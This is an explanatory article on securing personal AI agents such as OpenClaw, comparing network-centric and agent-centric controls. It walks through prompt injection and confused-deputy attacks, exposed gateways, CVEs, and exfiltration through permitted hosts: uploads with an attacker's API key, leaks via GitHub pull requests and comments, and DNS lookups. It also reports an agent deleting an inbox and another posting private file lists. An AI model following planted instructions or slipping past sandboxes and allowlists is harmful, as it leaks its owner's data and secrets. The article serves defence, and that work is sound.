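# Security models for personal AI agents that hold credentials and make API calls

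## What a personal AI agent holds and who can misuse it

A personal AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on one person's accounts and devices. Besides answering questions with text, as a chatbot does, it can read its owner's mail, change a calendar entry, run a program on the owner's computer or buy something from a shop. It does much of this by calling online services with the owner's passwords, keys and tokens, so anyone who can steer the agent can do much of what its owner can do online.

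Engineers secure personal AI agents in two broad ways. The network-centric model controls which machines may reach which addresses, and from where, as when a firewall blocks outside connections to a home computer. The agent-centric model controls what each agent may do to which resource, on whose behalf, and for which task. For example, a rule might let an agent draft mail but not send it. Security writers use both labels loosely, and a single installation can combine elements of each model.

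Suppose Ana, a programmer, runs a personal agent on her laptop. It reads and sends her email, edits her calendar and has a token for the online code repositories she shares with her colleagues. She gives it instructions through Telegram, a messaging app.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, made agents like Ana's popular. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Warelay. According to *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, it began as a WhatsApp integration that connected the phone app to a coding agent, which could already run commands on a computer. The project was then renamed CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. The newsletter catalaize, in *OpenClaw*, attributes the renaming to legal pressure from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude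 models.

On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. By then, Reuters (2026) reported, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where its developers share the code. The foundation is now an American non-profit, and OpenAI is one of its major donors. When they announced the foundation, OpenClaw's leaders claimed 4.5 million new agents a week but did not explain how they count them.

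OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, aiming to make installation easier. First-time setup now starts from what is already on the user's computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys. This also affects security, because the agent starts with credentials that the user obtained for other purposes. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups in October.

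Businesses have been more reluctant than individuals to use these agents. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, wrote that IT departments in most organisations ban them by default. Lin had a reason to stress the bans, because he was announcing an edition of OpenClaw meant to end them, but Thoughtworks also restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems. At the end of September 2026, the enterprise edition had not reached version 1.0, and Lin described it as fit for internal pilots.

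Larger companies have built rivals. In Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, one user counted personal agents from Perplexity, NVIDIA, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor makes many of the security decisions. Anthropic's Claude Duet, for example, works on a virtual machine with its own browser. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*, Anthropic says Duet does not directly see passwords or sign-in tokens and needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file. OpenClaw leaves most such choices to the owner. Its default for a single trusted user, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, is to run commands on the computer without asking first.

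### From a message to an effect

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, which predates version 2.0, describes the central program in an OpenClaw installation, called the gateway. The gateway runs all the time and keeps connections open to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging channels. The owner's control programs connect to it, and so do "nodes", which are phones or other computers that offer the agent a camera, a screen recording or a location. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach the gateway, although some owners have opened theirs to the internet. A new device needs approval before it can connect, but the gateway can approve it automatically if the connection comes from the same machine.

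The harness is the other ordinary program in the system. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Some of that context comes from skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a certain kind of job or using a certain service. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full text when a task needs it.

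Ana writes in Telegram: "Move my Thursday call with Marta to Friday and let her know." Telegram delivers the message, and the gateway checks that it comes from an account on Ana's list of permitted senders. The harness then sends the model its context, which consists of standing instructions, descriptions of skills and tools, notes from earlier conversations, the recent exchange and the new message. Unless Ana runs a model on her own hardware, the context goes to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, in a request that includes a separate credential identifying the account to charge.

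The model has no connection to Ana's calendar, so it returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here, the call is to search for Marta's name among Thursday's events. The harness checks the call against any rules Ana has set, turns it into an API request (a message in the format the calendar service accepts from other programs), and attaches Ana's calendar token. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scope, the set of operations the token permits, includes reading events. The request doesn't show whether Ana or anyone else asked for the search.

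The service returns the event, the harness adds it to the context, and the model produces another tool call to move the event to Friday. The model then calls the mail tool to write to Marta. When Marta answers, her words will enter the context alongside Ana's. Finally, the gateway sends a confirmation to Telegram and the harness saves a transcript. The agent also keeps longer-term notes as plain text files on the disk and can run on a schedule, as TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* explains. The agent may therefore read tomorrow's mail before Ana sends it any message.

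### The credentials

Moving one call took as many as four credentials: one for Telegram, one for the model provider, one for the calendar and one for the mail. An agent may hold any of these kinds:

- Password: the secret with which a person logs in, and which usually opens the whole account.
- Session cookie: a string that a website gives the browser after a login, so that the user need not log in again on every page.
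- API key: a string that a service issues to a program or its developer, often with no expiry date.
- OAuth access token: a string that lets a program perform certain operations on a user's account for a limited time.
- OAuth refresh token: a longer-lived string that a program exchanges for new access tokens.
- SSH key: a private key that proves a user's identity to servers and code hosts without itself crossing the network.

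Session cookies, API keys and ordinary access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, including a thief. An SSH private key is never sent with the request, but a thief who copies the key file from the disk can also use it unless a passphrase or hardware device protects it.

OAuth is a standard that lets Ana give a program limited access to an account without giving it her password. The program sends her browser to the service, where she logs in and sees which permissions, called scopes, the program wants. If she agrees, the service sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token and often a refresh token. The program attaches the access token to each request and uses the refresh token to get a new one when it expires. Ana can withdraw the permission later without changing her password. PromptQL, a vendor in this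 market, recommends in *How to Automate API Authentication for AI Agents* (2026) a separate token for each user rather than one shared across a company, because the service then applies each user's own limits. This point follows from how the tokens work. An access token's short life protects Ana less if the refresh token is stored with it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of the firm KloudStax, says such a refresh token is in effect a long-lived secret. Scopes are also coarse, so permission to send mail normally covers any message to anyone.

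OpenClaw keeps its credentials in a folder on the owner's computer, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets. The folder holds WhatsApp credentials, logins for model providers, and access and refresh tokens for services the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and services. It also holds transcripts, which can include private messages, file contents, and any passwords pasted into the chat. The developers recommend full-disk encryption and file permissions that shut out other users of the computer. Neither measure stops a program running under the owner's account from reading the folder while the owner is logged in.

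### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives Ana's order and Marta's letter in the same context, and nothing there reliably marks which sentences have Ana's authority. If the letter contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this kind of attack prompt injection. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands through a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping code separate from data, but they have no equivalent for a language model, because its instructions are themselves data. If an owner asks for a summary of a web page, text hidden in the page may therefore lead the agent to send a private file to a stranger.

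Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent becomes dangerous when it has the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate or act externally. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk*, finds all three in OpenClaw. Thoughtworks points out that access to a mailbox is enough to provide all three, because strangers can write to it, it contains private information, and the agent can send mail from it. Ana's agent would therefore meet the condition even without access to her calendar and repositories.

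OpenClaw's developers do not treat prompt injection alone as a flaw in their program. They close such reports without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can access). They advise assuming that outsiders can manipulate the model and limiting the damage in advance. This principle is reasonable, but it makes protection depend entirely on the limits, and in the default single-user installation the model can run nearly any command that Ana could run herself.

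The mail service accepts the stranger's request because of a problem that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy*, long before there were language models. His example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, and involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about the programming language's features to a file in a system directory, so it had permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. According to EPFL's summary, a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, which it did, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

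The user could not have accessed the billing file directly. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture notes from UT Austin, traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler acted partly for the user and partly for the system, and the access check did not distinguish between them. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. The episode convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are references that both name a resource and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and he had no reference to the billing file to give.

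Ana's agent can become the same kind of deputy. A stranger who cannot log in to her mail can still send her a message. If the model follows instructions in that message, the harness attaches Ana's token to the stranger's request, and the mail service accepts the request because the token is valid. The agent is easier to misuse than Tymshare's compiler was, because a message can change which steps the agent takes, while the compiler's user could change only one file name in a program with fixed steps.

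### Five sources of harm

Someone may plant text in a letter, shared document, calendar invitation or web page that the agent reads. They don't need Ana's passwords or a connection to her laptop, because the agent fetches the text as it works. The effect can outlast the task. Ying and colleagues describe how an attacker can get a false preference into the agent's memory, where it influences later, unrelated tasks.

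Malicious code on the same machine does not need to trick the agent with text. It may come with a skill, a software package or an infected download. OpenClaw's developers warn that any process with file access can read the agent's transcripts, and advise owners to treat disk access as the trust boundary.

A remote attacker starts with no access to the laptop and tries to get in over the network. The gateway is an obvious target because whoever controls it gains the permissions Ana has given the agent. The attacker may find the gateway open to the internet or exploit a flaw in the software.

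Someone who takes over Ana's messaging account, perhaps with a stolen phone, can misuse her agent without exploiting a software flaw. The gateway identifies approved senders by account, so it accepts the attacker's messages as Ana's. In OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, so the attacker can reach Ana's mail and repositories through chat without learning a token. Group chats carry a milder form of this risk. Sims warned in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* that other members could give the agent orders. OpenClaw's developers write that in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

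An agent can cause harm through its own error, without an attacker. Ying and colleagues recount a widely reported case in which a user had told OpenClaw not to delete any mail. A very long mail thread filled the context, automatic compression dropped older material, including the user's instruction, and the agent deleted the entire inbox. Padmanabhan reports that another user casually asked for a list of the files in his home directory, and the agent posted the list to a group chat. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The instruction not to delete mail was only text in the context, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

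### What Ana has to protect

Against these five sources of harm, Ana has five things to protect:

- the machine, on which the agent can run commands and from which an intruder could try her other devices;
- the secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens themselves;
- the authority that the secrets carry, such as the power to send mail in her name or change her colleagues' code;
- the data, including what other people have written to her in confidence;
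- the record of who did what.

Secrets and authority need separate protection, because an attacker can misuse one without obtaining the other. Malicious code may copy the mail token and use it from another country. Someone who plants a letter for the agent to read may get it to forward Ana's correspondence without ever seeing the token.

The record matters most after something has gone wrong. Thakker told Help Net Security that if an agent uses a person's login, nobody can distinguish its actions from that person's. If Ana's agent has used her personal token and a back door turns up in one of her repositories, the code host's log will show Ana's name whether she wrote the change, the agent made it by mistake, or a thief used her phone to order it.

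## How the network-centric model works

Under the network-centric model, a firewall, a proxy or an operating-system setting controls whether a host may open a given connection. A host is any machine with a network address, such as Ana's laptop, the calendar company's server or a stranger's computer. The decision depends on where the connection starts, where it leads and which port it uses. A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. The decision does not depend on whether Ana asked for the connection or what her agent will do once it is open.

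Inbound control limits who can reach Ana's machine, and outbound control limits what programs on her machine can reach. One can be strict while the other is absent. For example, a home router normally turns away connections that start outside but lets any program on the home network connect to any server on the internet.

### Inbound control

A program that waits for connections must bind to one or more of the machine's addresses, meaning it listens for connections there. A program that binds only to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", can't receive connections directly from other computers. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes the main choices in OpenClaw's setup. "Loopback" keeps the gateway local. "LAN" opens it on every network interface, which can expose it to the whole internet if it runs on a rented server with a public address. "Tailscale" admits only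 devices on the owner's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that joins chosen machines wherever they are.

A firewall adds a second barrier by discarding unwanted traffic before any program receives it, which helps when a program accepts connections from more of the network than its owner realises. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the project's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel for owners who run OpenClaw on a remote server. The owner logs in to the server with an SSH key and reaches the gateway through that encrypted connection, so the gateway's port stays closed to everyone else.

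Ana doesn't need any of this to message her agent from her phone. The gateway opens the connection to Telegram, and her messages arrive over that connection. Inbound control doesn't check them, so it doesn't protect against a thief who has her phone.

### Outbound control

The strictest outbound rule is no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard sandbox for the company's coding agent, Codex, keeps the network off on a user's own computer until the user turns it on. Many jobs, such as converting a file or testing a program, need no connection, but a personal agent as a whole needs one to reach the mail service, the calendar and usually a model provider.

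An agent's owner can set an egress allowlist, a list of the only outside destinations that a machine or sandbox may contact. A proxy, a program that forwards requests for other programs, usually enforces the list. This works only if programs in the sandbox can't bypass the proxy and connect directly. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore allows outside connections only through a proxy running outside the sandbox. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, sends outside traffic from its agent sandboxes through a web proxy and blocks all other kinds of connection.

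Someone also has to decide what happens when an agent needs a destination that nobody listed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that, internally, Codex may contact expected destinations, may not contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings block pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. Claude Code also asks the user about a new domain unless an administrator has configured it to refuse. Asking keeps the agent useful for web research, but the person deciding may have little more than a domain name to judge by.

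### What each checkpoint can see

Suppose Ana's agent reschedules her call with Marta, and the request passes through a checkpoint on its way to the calendar service. What the checkpoint can decide depends on how much of the request it can read.

A packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall, reads the addresses and port numbers on each packet. These show that the laptop is contacting a certain numerical address on the port for encrypted web traffic. The address doesn't reliably identify the service, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, and a service's addresses change.

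A proxy usually gets the host name from the agent's program, which requests a connection to, say, the calendar service before encrypting anything. The proxy checks the name against its list and, if the name is permitted, passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in proxy decides by the requested host name and does not decrypt the connection. A program can get around this check through domain fronting, which means requesting a permitted domain and then, inside the encrypted traffic, addressing a different site on the same hosting network. Docker's documentation and Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* both warn of domain fronting. Formal's paper argues for inspecting the contents of requests, a service that Formal sells.

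A proxy has to decrypt a request to read its contents. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the service. It can then see the method (whether the request reads or changes something), the path (which event or file it concerns) and the body (the new date, or the text of a letter). Cloudflare, a network-services company, documents a sandbox whose owner can write rules based on these details. One example refuses every web request except those using GET, the method for reading data.

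| Checkpoint | What it can see | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Addresses, ports and type of traffic | Refuse all outside connections to the gateway's port |
| Proxy without decryption | The requested host name as well | Allow the calendar service and refuse unlisted sites |
| Proxy with decryption | Method, path and body as well | Allow reading from a code repository and refuse changes |

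A proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic only if the agent's machine trusts a certificate that the proxy's owner controls, and some programs refuse to accept one. An attacker who takes over the proxy gets every token and private message that passes through it. The same access lets the proxy attach a secret that the agent never holds. A decrypted request still doesn't show who prompted it.

### From the perimeter to BeyondCorp

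For decades, companies assumed that anything inside their networks was safe. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this perimeter model to a castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Anyone who got past the gate, including an intruder, had ready access to the internal applications. As staff took their laptops home and companies moved their applications to the cloud, the perimeter enclosed fewer and fewer of the devices and applications it was supposed to protect.

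The Jericho Forum publicised the limits of trusting a network location in 2004, according to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the American standards institute NIST. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later used the name "zero trust" for the alternative, in which a person or machine earns no trust merely by being on a particular network. Google began its own redesign after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*.

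Google put its internal applications on the public internet, behind a proxy that checks every request. Ward and Beyer follow an engineer who opens the company's code-review application from a café:

1. The laptop presents a certificate that Google issued to that one device.
2. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it sends the engineer to a login page, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity and then issues a short-lived token.
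3. An access control engine checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. A laptop without recent security updates, for example, may drop to a lower level.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the application. It repeats the checks on the next request.

The same engineer at a desk in a Google building goes through the same checks. Location can still affect the decision, for instance when a user connects from somewhere new, but being in the building no longer grants access by itself.

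BeyondCorp lies between the network-centric and agent-centric models. It evaluates each request according to who is making it, and its rules can require less for viewing a bug tracker entry than for updating one. But the actor is a person at a known device. Suppose Ana's employer had such a system and her agent worked through her browser. The agent's requests would carry her laptop's certificate and her login token, so the engine would treat them as hers and could not limit the agent to today's task. Silverlock also observes in *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare, that BeyondCorp assumed a human at a device, working at human speed. He notes that Google's more recent Beyond Zero moves the decision from the application to the individual action.

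Few organisations have abandoned network controls as a result. Rose and colleagues expected most to run zero trust alongside perimeter defences, and agent owners have new reasons to keep both.

### What network controls do for an agent

An inbound rule can close the gateway's control port even if the software behind it is insecure. An attacker who can't connect to the port can't directly exploit a weak password or a login flaw, even one Ana doesn't know about.

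An outbound rule limits the damage after something else has failed. If the agent follows instructions in a planted letter and tries to send Ana's files to a server the attacker has just set up, an allowlist blocks the transfer because the server is not on it. This works even if the checkpoint does not detect the attack in the letter. Data can still leave through permitted services, but the attacker has to find a way to use one of them.

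Network rules also cover programs that the harness doesn't check. Agents usually have a tool that runs commands, and a command can start a script, which can start further programs, called child processes. The harness checks the original tool call but not the connections that child processes open on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that the network rules in their coding agents apply to every script and subprocess that a command starts. Silverlock's main reason for having a network layer is that careful checks on tool calls achieve little if the agent can open an arbitrary connection to the internet. He also wants the two layers to fail independently, so that a request that gets past the harness through a bug is still subject to the network policy. Cloudflare sells network controls, but his argument applies to network controls from any source.

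Agents on rented cloud servers face another danger from the cloud's metadata service, a local address where a program can get information about its server and, on many servers, temporary credentials to the owner's cloud account. The service often requires no password, on the assumption that any program on the server is entitled to the information. A planted instruction could get an agent to fetch the address like an ordinary web page, which would bring the credentials into the model's context. Blocking the address for the agent's sandbox prevents this, provided the proxy also blocks requests for it.

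These benefits explain why James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs on Security (2026) that he would not use such an agent without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules for inbound and outbound traffic. He thought many people were running the agent on their laptops without these protections.

### Gateways open to the internet

Some owners went further and opened the gateway to everyone. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reports that on 25 January 2026 a security researcher identified hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by breaking into them, described a similar find in an article that Krebs on Security summarised. He said an outsider could use a misconfigured interface to read months of private messages and the agent's whole configuration file,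 including every credential in it. The outsider could also send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic.

Larger scans followed. Censys, which keeps a searchable index of internet-connected machines, looked for web pages with the control panel's title under either of the project's two earlier names. Cruz's team at Bitsight, a security-ratings company, scanned the entire internet every day for the gateway's default port, 18789. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported a count that SecurityScorecard, a rival ratings company, published on 9 February. At the end of March, the CyberDesserts newsletter's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gave a new figure from Censys.

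| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | MITRE | Interfaces that one researcher identified | Hundreds |
| 31 January | Censys | Instances in its index | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct instances over the whole period | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
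| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Instances that answered on the day | 63,070 |

The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Bitsight's total includes gateways that were online for a single day, and SecurityScorecard found more instances than addresses. SecurityScorecard's count also changed over time. A press report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, cited a much higher figure from the same team. The team's public dashboard refreshes every 15 minutes, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026). CyberDesserts describes a sharp fall from February's peak, yet its March figure is nearly three times what Censys found in January. Comparing these two figures is not a reliable way to measure growth, because the January search would have missed any panel that already bore the name OpenClaw.

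Most of the exposed gateways Censys found still required a token, so a stranger could not necessarily use them. Estimates of how many had known flaws also vary. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of deployments, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63% as vulnerable. All of these companies sell security services and benefit from alarming totals, but using independent methods, they all found tens of thousands of reachable gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, who saw the first probes of port 18789 within minutes. Some probes tried prompt injection, while the more capable attackers ignored the model and attacked the gateway directly.

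OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default, according to Censys, the security company Oasis Security and OpenClaw's own security advisory. Techzine blamed the default settings, writing that OpenClaw listens on every network interface unless the owner changes it. Cruz's explanation fits the other three sources better: owners wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, often put it on a cheap cloud server, and set it to listen beyond the local machine. When the control panel then refused to work over an unencrypted remote connection, they looked for a way around that.

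One OpenClaw setting switches off the check on which device is connecting. A reverse proxy, a program on the server that passes requests from the internet to the gateway, can also create a weakness. Because those requests reach the gateway from its own machine, it can treat a stranger as a local user. Passwords did not always make up for these weaknesses, since OpenClaw accepted "a" as a password, and versions from before its latest name change could run without authentication. Bitsight found people still installing those versions in February.

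The scans therefore found gateways whose owners had undone the network-centric model's protection. They would not have detected gateways that stayed on the loopback address and were not behind such a proxy. Two flaws that became known in the same weeks put owners who had kept the default at risk.

### Attacks through the owner's browser

The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on the earlier flaw, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), on 1 February 2026. The flaw was in the control panel, the web page where an owner manages the gateway. The panel took a gateway address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address, and sent the owner's stored token there. A malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker. The attacker could then use it to change the gateway's sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the machine, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot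 has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026).

The loopback binding did not prevent this, because the owner's browser opened the outward connection and served as a bridge to the gateway. An egress allowlist around the agent's sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the token left through the browser, which runs outside the sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29 by making the panel ask the user to confirm a new gateway address. Techzine reported in February that most exposed instances were still running older versions.

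On 26 February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described another attack, which did not require a stolen token. Browsers generally stop a web page from reading other sites' data, but they allowed any page to open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the visitor's own machine. A hostile page could therefore reach a gateway that no outside computer could contact. The gateway did not limit wrong password guesses from the local machine, and it approved new devices from there without asking the owner. In a test, Oasis's researchers guessed the password from an unrelated website, registered as a trusted device and gave the agent orders without any visible sign to the user.

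Oasis wrote that any website could take over a developer's agent. The project's advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the problem serious but conditional. The attack required the owner to visit a malicious page and the gateway to use a password weak enough to guess. Gateways protected by a long random token were not vulnerable. Oasis sells a product for governing agents' access and had reason to stress the danger, but its test attack succeeded against a gateway at its default network location.

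The developers released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. For direct connections from a browser, the gateway now checks which website the request comes from, limits failed password attempts even on the local machine, and no longer silently approves clients other than its own control panel. The website check goes beyond the network-centric model. The owner's panel and the hostile page connect from the same laptop to the same port, so the gateway can tell them apart only by identifying what is calling.

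Other checks for "local" have failed since. Versions before 2026.4.2 did not recognise an unusual spelling of "localhost", and GitLab's *GHSA-f5fm-9jmp-c88r* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to redirect the agent's browser control to services on the owner's machine. The February fix also did not change how the gateway treats ordinary programs on the laptop. Malicious code that arrives with a skill or a download connects from the local machine, as the owner's own tools do, and sends no website name for the gateway to check.

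## What a permitted connection can still carry

Suppose Ana moves her agent into a sandbox and gives the sandbox an egress allowlist with three entries: her mail service, the host of the code repositories she shares with colleagues, and the company that runs the model. She might then reason that her data is safe:

1. Data can leave the sandbox only through a permitted host.
2. A permitted host delivers data only to Ana's own accounts.
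3. Therefore, no data reaches an attacker.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and nobody else controls Ana's accounts. Careful engineering can make the first premise true or nearly true, but the second is false for all three hosts on her list.

### Traffic that bypasses the list

An allowlist filters only the traffic that passes through it, and name lookups can bypass it. Before a program contacts a host, it normally requests the host's numerical address from a name server, which can pass the request on to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data hidden in the requested name, even if the program never connects to the host. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a case that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Claude Code required user approval for most commands but ran a few network commands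 without it, and those could leak data through name lookups.

Some tools run outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with restricted network access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass those restrictions, which the documentation mentions but users can easily miss. Silverlock adds that a remote MCP server has its own internet connections, which the rules on the agent's machine don't cover.

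If the whole agent runs on a vendor's servers, the owner's network may carry none of the relevant traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the tool search the inbox and put what it found into a web request. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. The case was a demonstration rather than a campaign against real users, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 after researchers reported it in June.

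Ana can close most of these gaps on her machine by blocking direct name lookups from the sandbox and turning off tools that run elsewhere. The Alliance recommends disabling web search unless a task needs it, but this makes an agent much less useful for research.

### One host, many customers

A host name identifies a service but not an account on it. Ana's three hosts serve many customers, and an attacker can be one of those customers. The mail service will also deliver to addresses at any other mail company. The second premise would hold if her list contained only a backup server that nobody else could use.

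| Permitted host | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Send Marta the new time of the call | Send Ana's correspondence to a stranger |
| Code host | Propose a bug fix in a shared repository | Copy text from a private repository into a public one |
| Model provider | Send the context for Ana's next message, using her API key | Upload one of Ana's files, using the attacker's API key |

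A proxy that does not decrypt traffic gets the same host name for both requests in each row. It could detect an unusually large upload, but a password or a salary fits in a very short message.

### Uploads to the model provider

In October 2025, Rehberger showed how an attacker could use an agent's connection to its model provider. The provider may seem the safest entry on the list, since the agent can't work without it and already sends it Ana's data. Anthropic had recently let Claude make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of hosts, mainly for installing software, but the list included Anthropic's own API.

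Anthropic's API lets customers upload files to their accounts. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes a document whose hidden instructions made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's API key. The file then appeared in the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes. Claude refused many of his attempts, and he had to rework the document before the attack worked reliably.

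The service accepted the key in the document because it was a valid bearer credential for a real account. The attacker did not steal or misuse any of the victim's credentials, so Ana could still lose files this way even if she kept all her own keys away from the model.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its security reporting programme. Five days later the company confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed an error in its process. The weakness remained in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same kind of upload from a folder of confidential property documents. Cowork did not ask the user to approve any step. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors companies' AI products, but its demonstration matches Rehberger's, and Anthropic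 later described the problem in similar terms.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Cowork, reported by an outside party, in which the proxy allowed an upload because its destination, Anthropic's API, was on the allowlist. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a host permits every function the agent can reach there, including uploads to other people's accounts.

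Anthropic's fix was a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an API key from a planted document. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in his report. Anthropic says the check has to happen on the user's side because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

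### Publication through the code host

On a code host, an attacker may not need the agent to use a different account. Anyone can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, and anyone can read the pull requests (proposed code changes) there.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that leaked private data through an agent's permitted connection to GitHub. Invariant's researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, and connected an agent to it through GitHub's official MCP server. They then filed an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and put information from them into a pull request in the public one. This information included the names of private projects, the user's plan to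 move to South America and the user's salary.

An egress allowlist would not have stopped this, because all the data passed through GitHub. Anthropic's check on the account would not have stopped it either, because the agent used the owner's token throughout. Claude Desktop, the program used for the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose to always allow them.

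*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) traces the problem to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. Invariant did not blame a bug in the MCP server and argued that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. It recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and gives an example rule that allows only one repository per session. Invariant sells the software that enforces this rule, but an owner could get much of the same effect from a token limited to one repository.

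In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a related attack called "Comment and Control". He and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs when something happens in a repository. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text planted in titles, comments and issues worked against all three products. The agents published secrets they had access to, such as API keys, in GitHub comments, logs or proposed code.

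GitHub's Copilot agent had the strongest defences of the three. It filtered secrets out of the environment where commands ran, scanned code for secrets before publishing it, and had a firewall with an allowlist. According to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's article, the attack got past all of them. The firewall had to permit GitHub because the agent publishes its work there, so the attack sent the secrets out in an ordinary code submission.

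The vendors made only limited changes:

- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and expanded its security documentation. It said it had not designed the tool to resist prompt injection.
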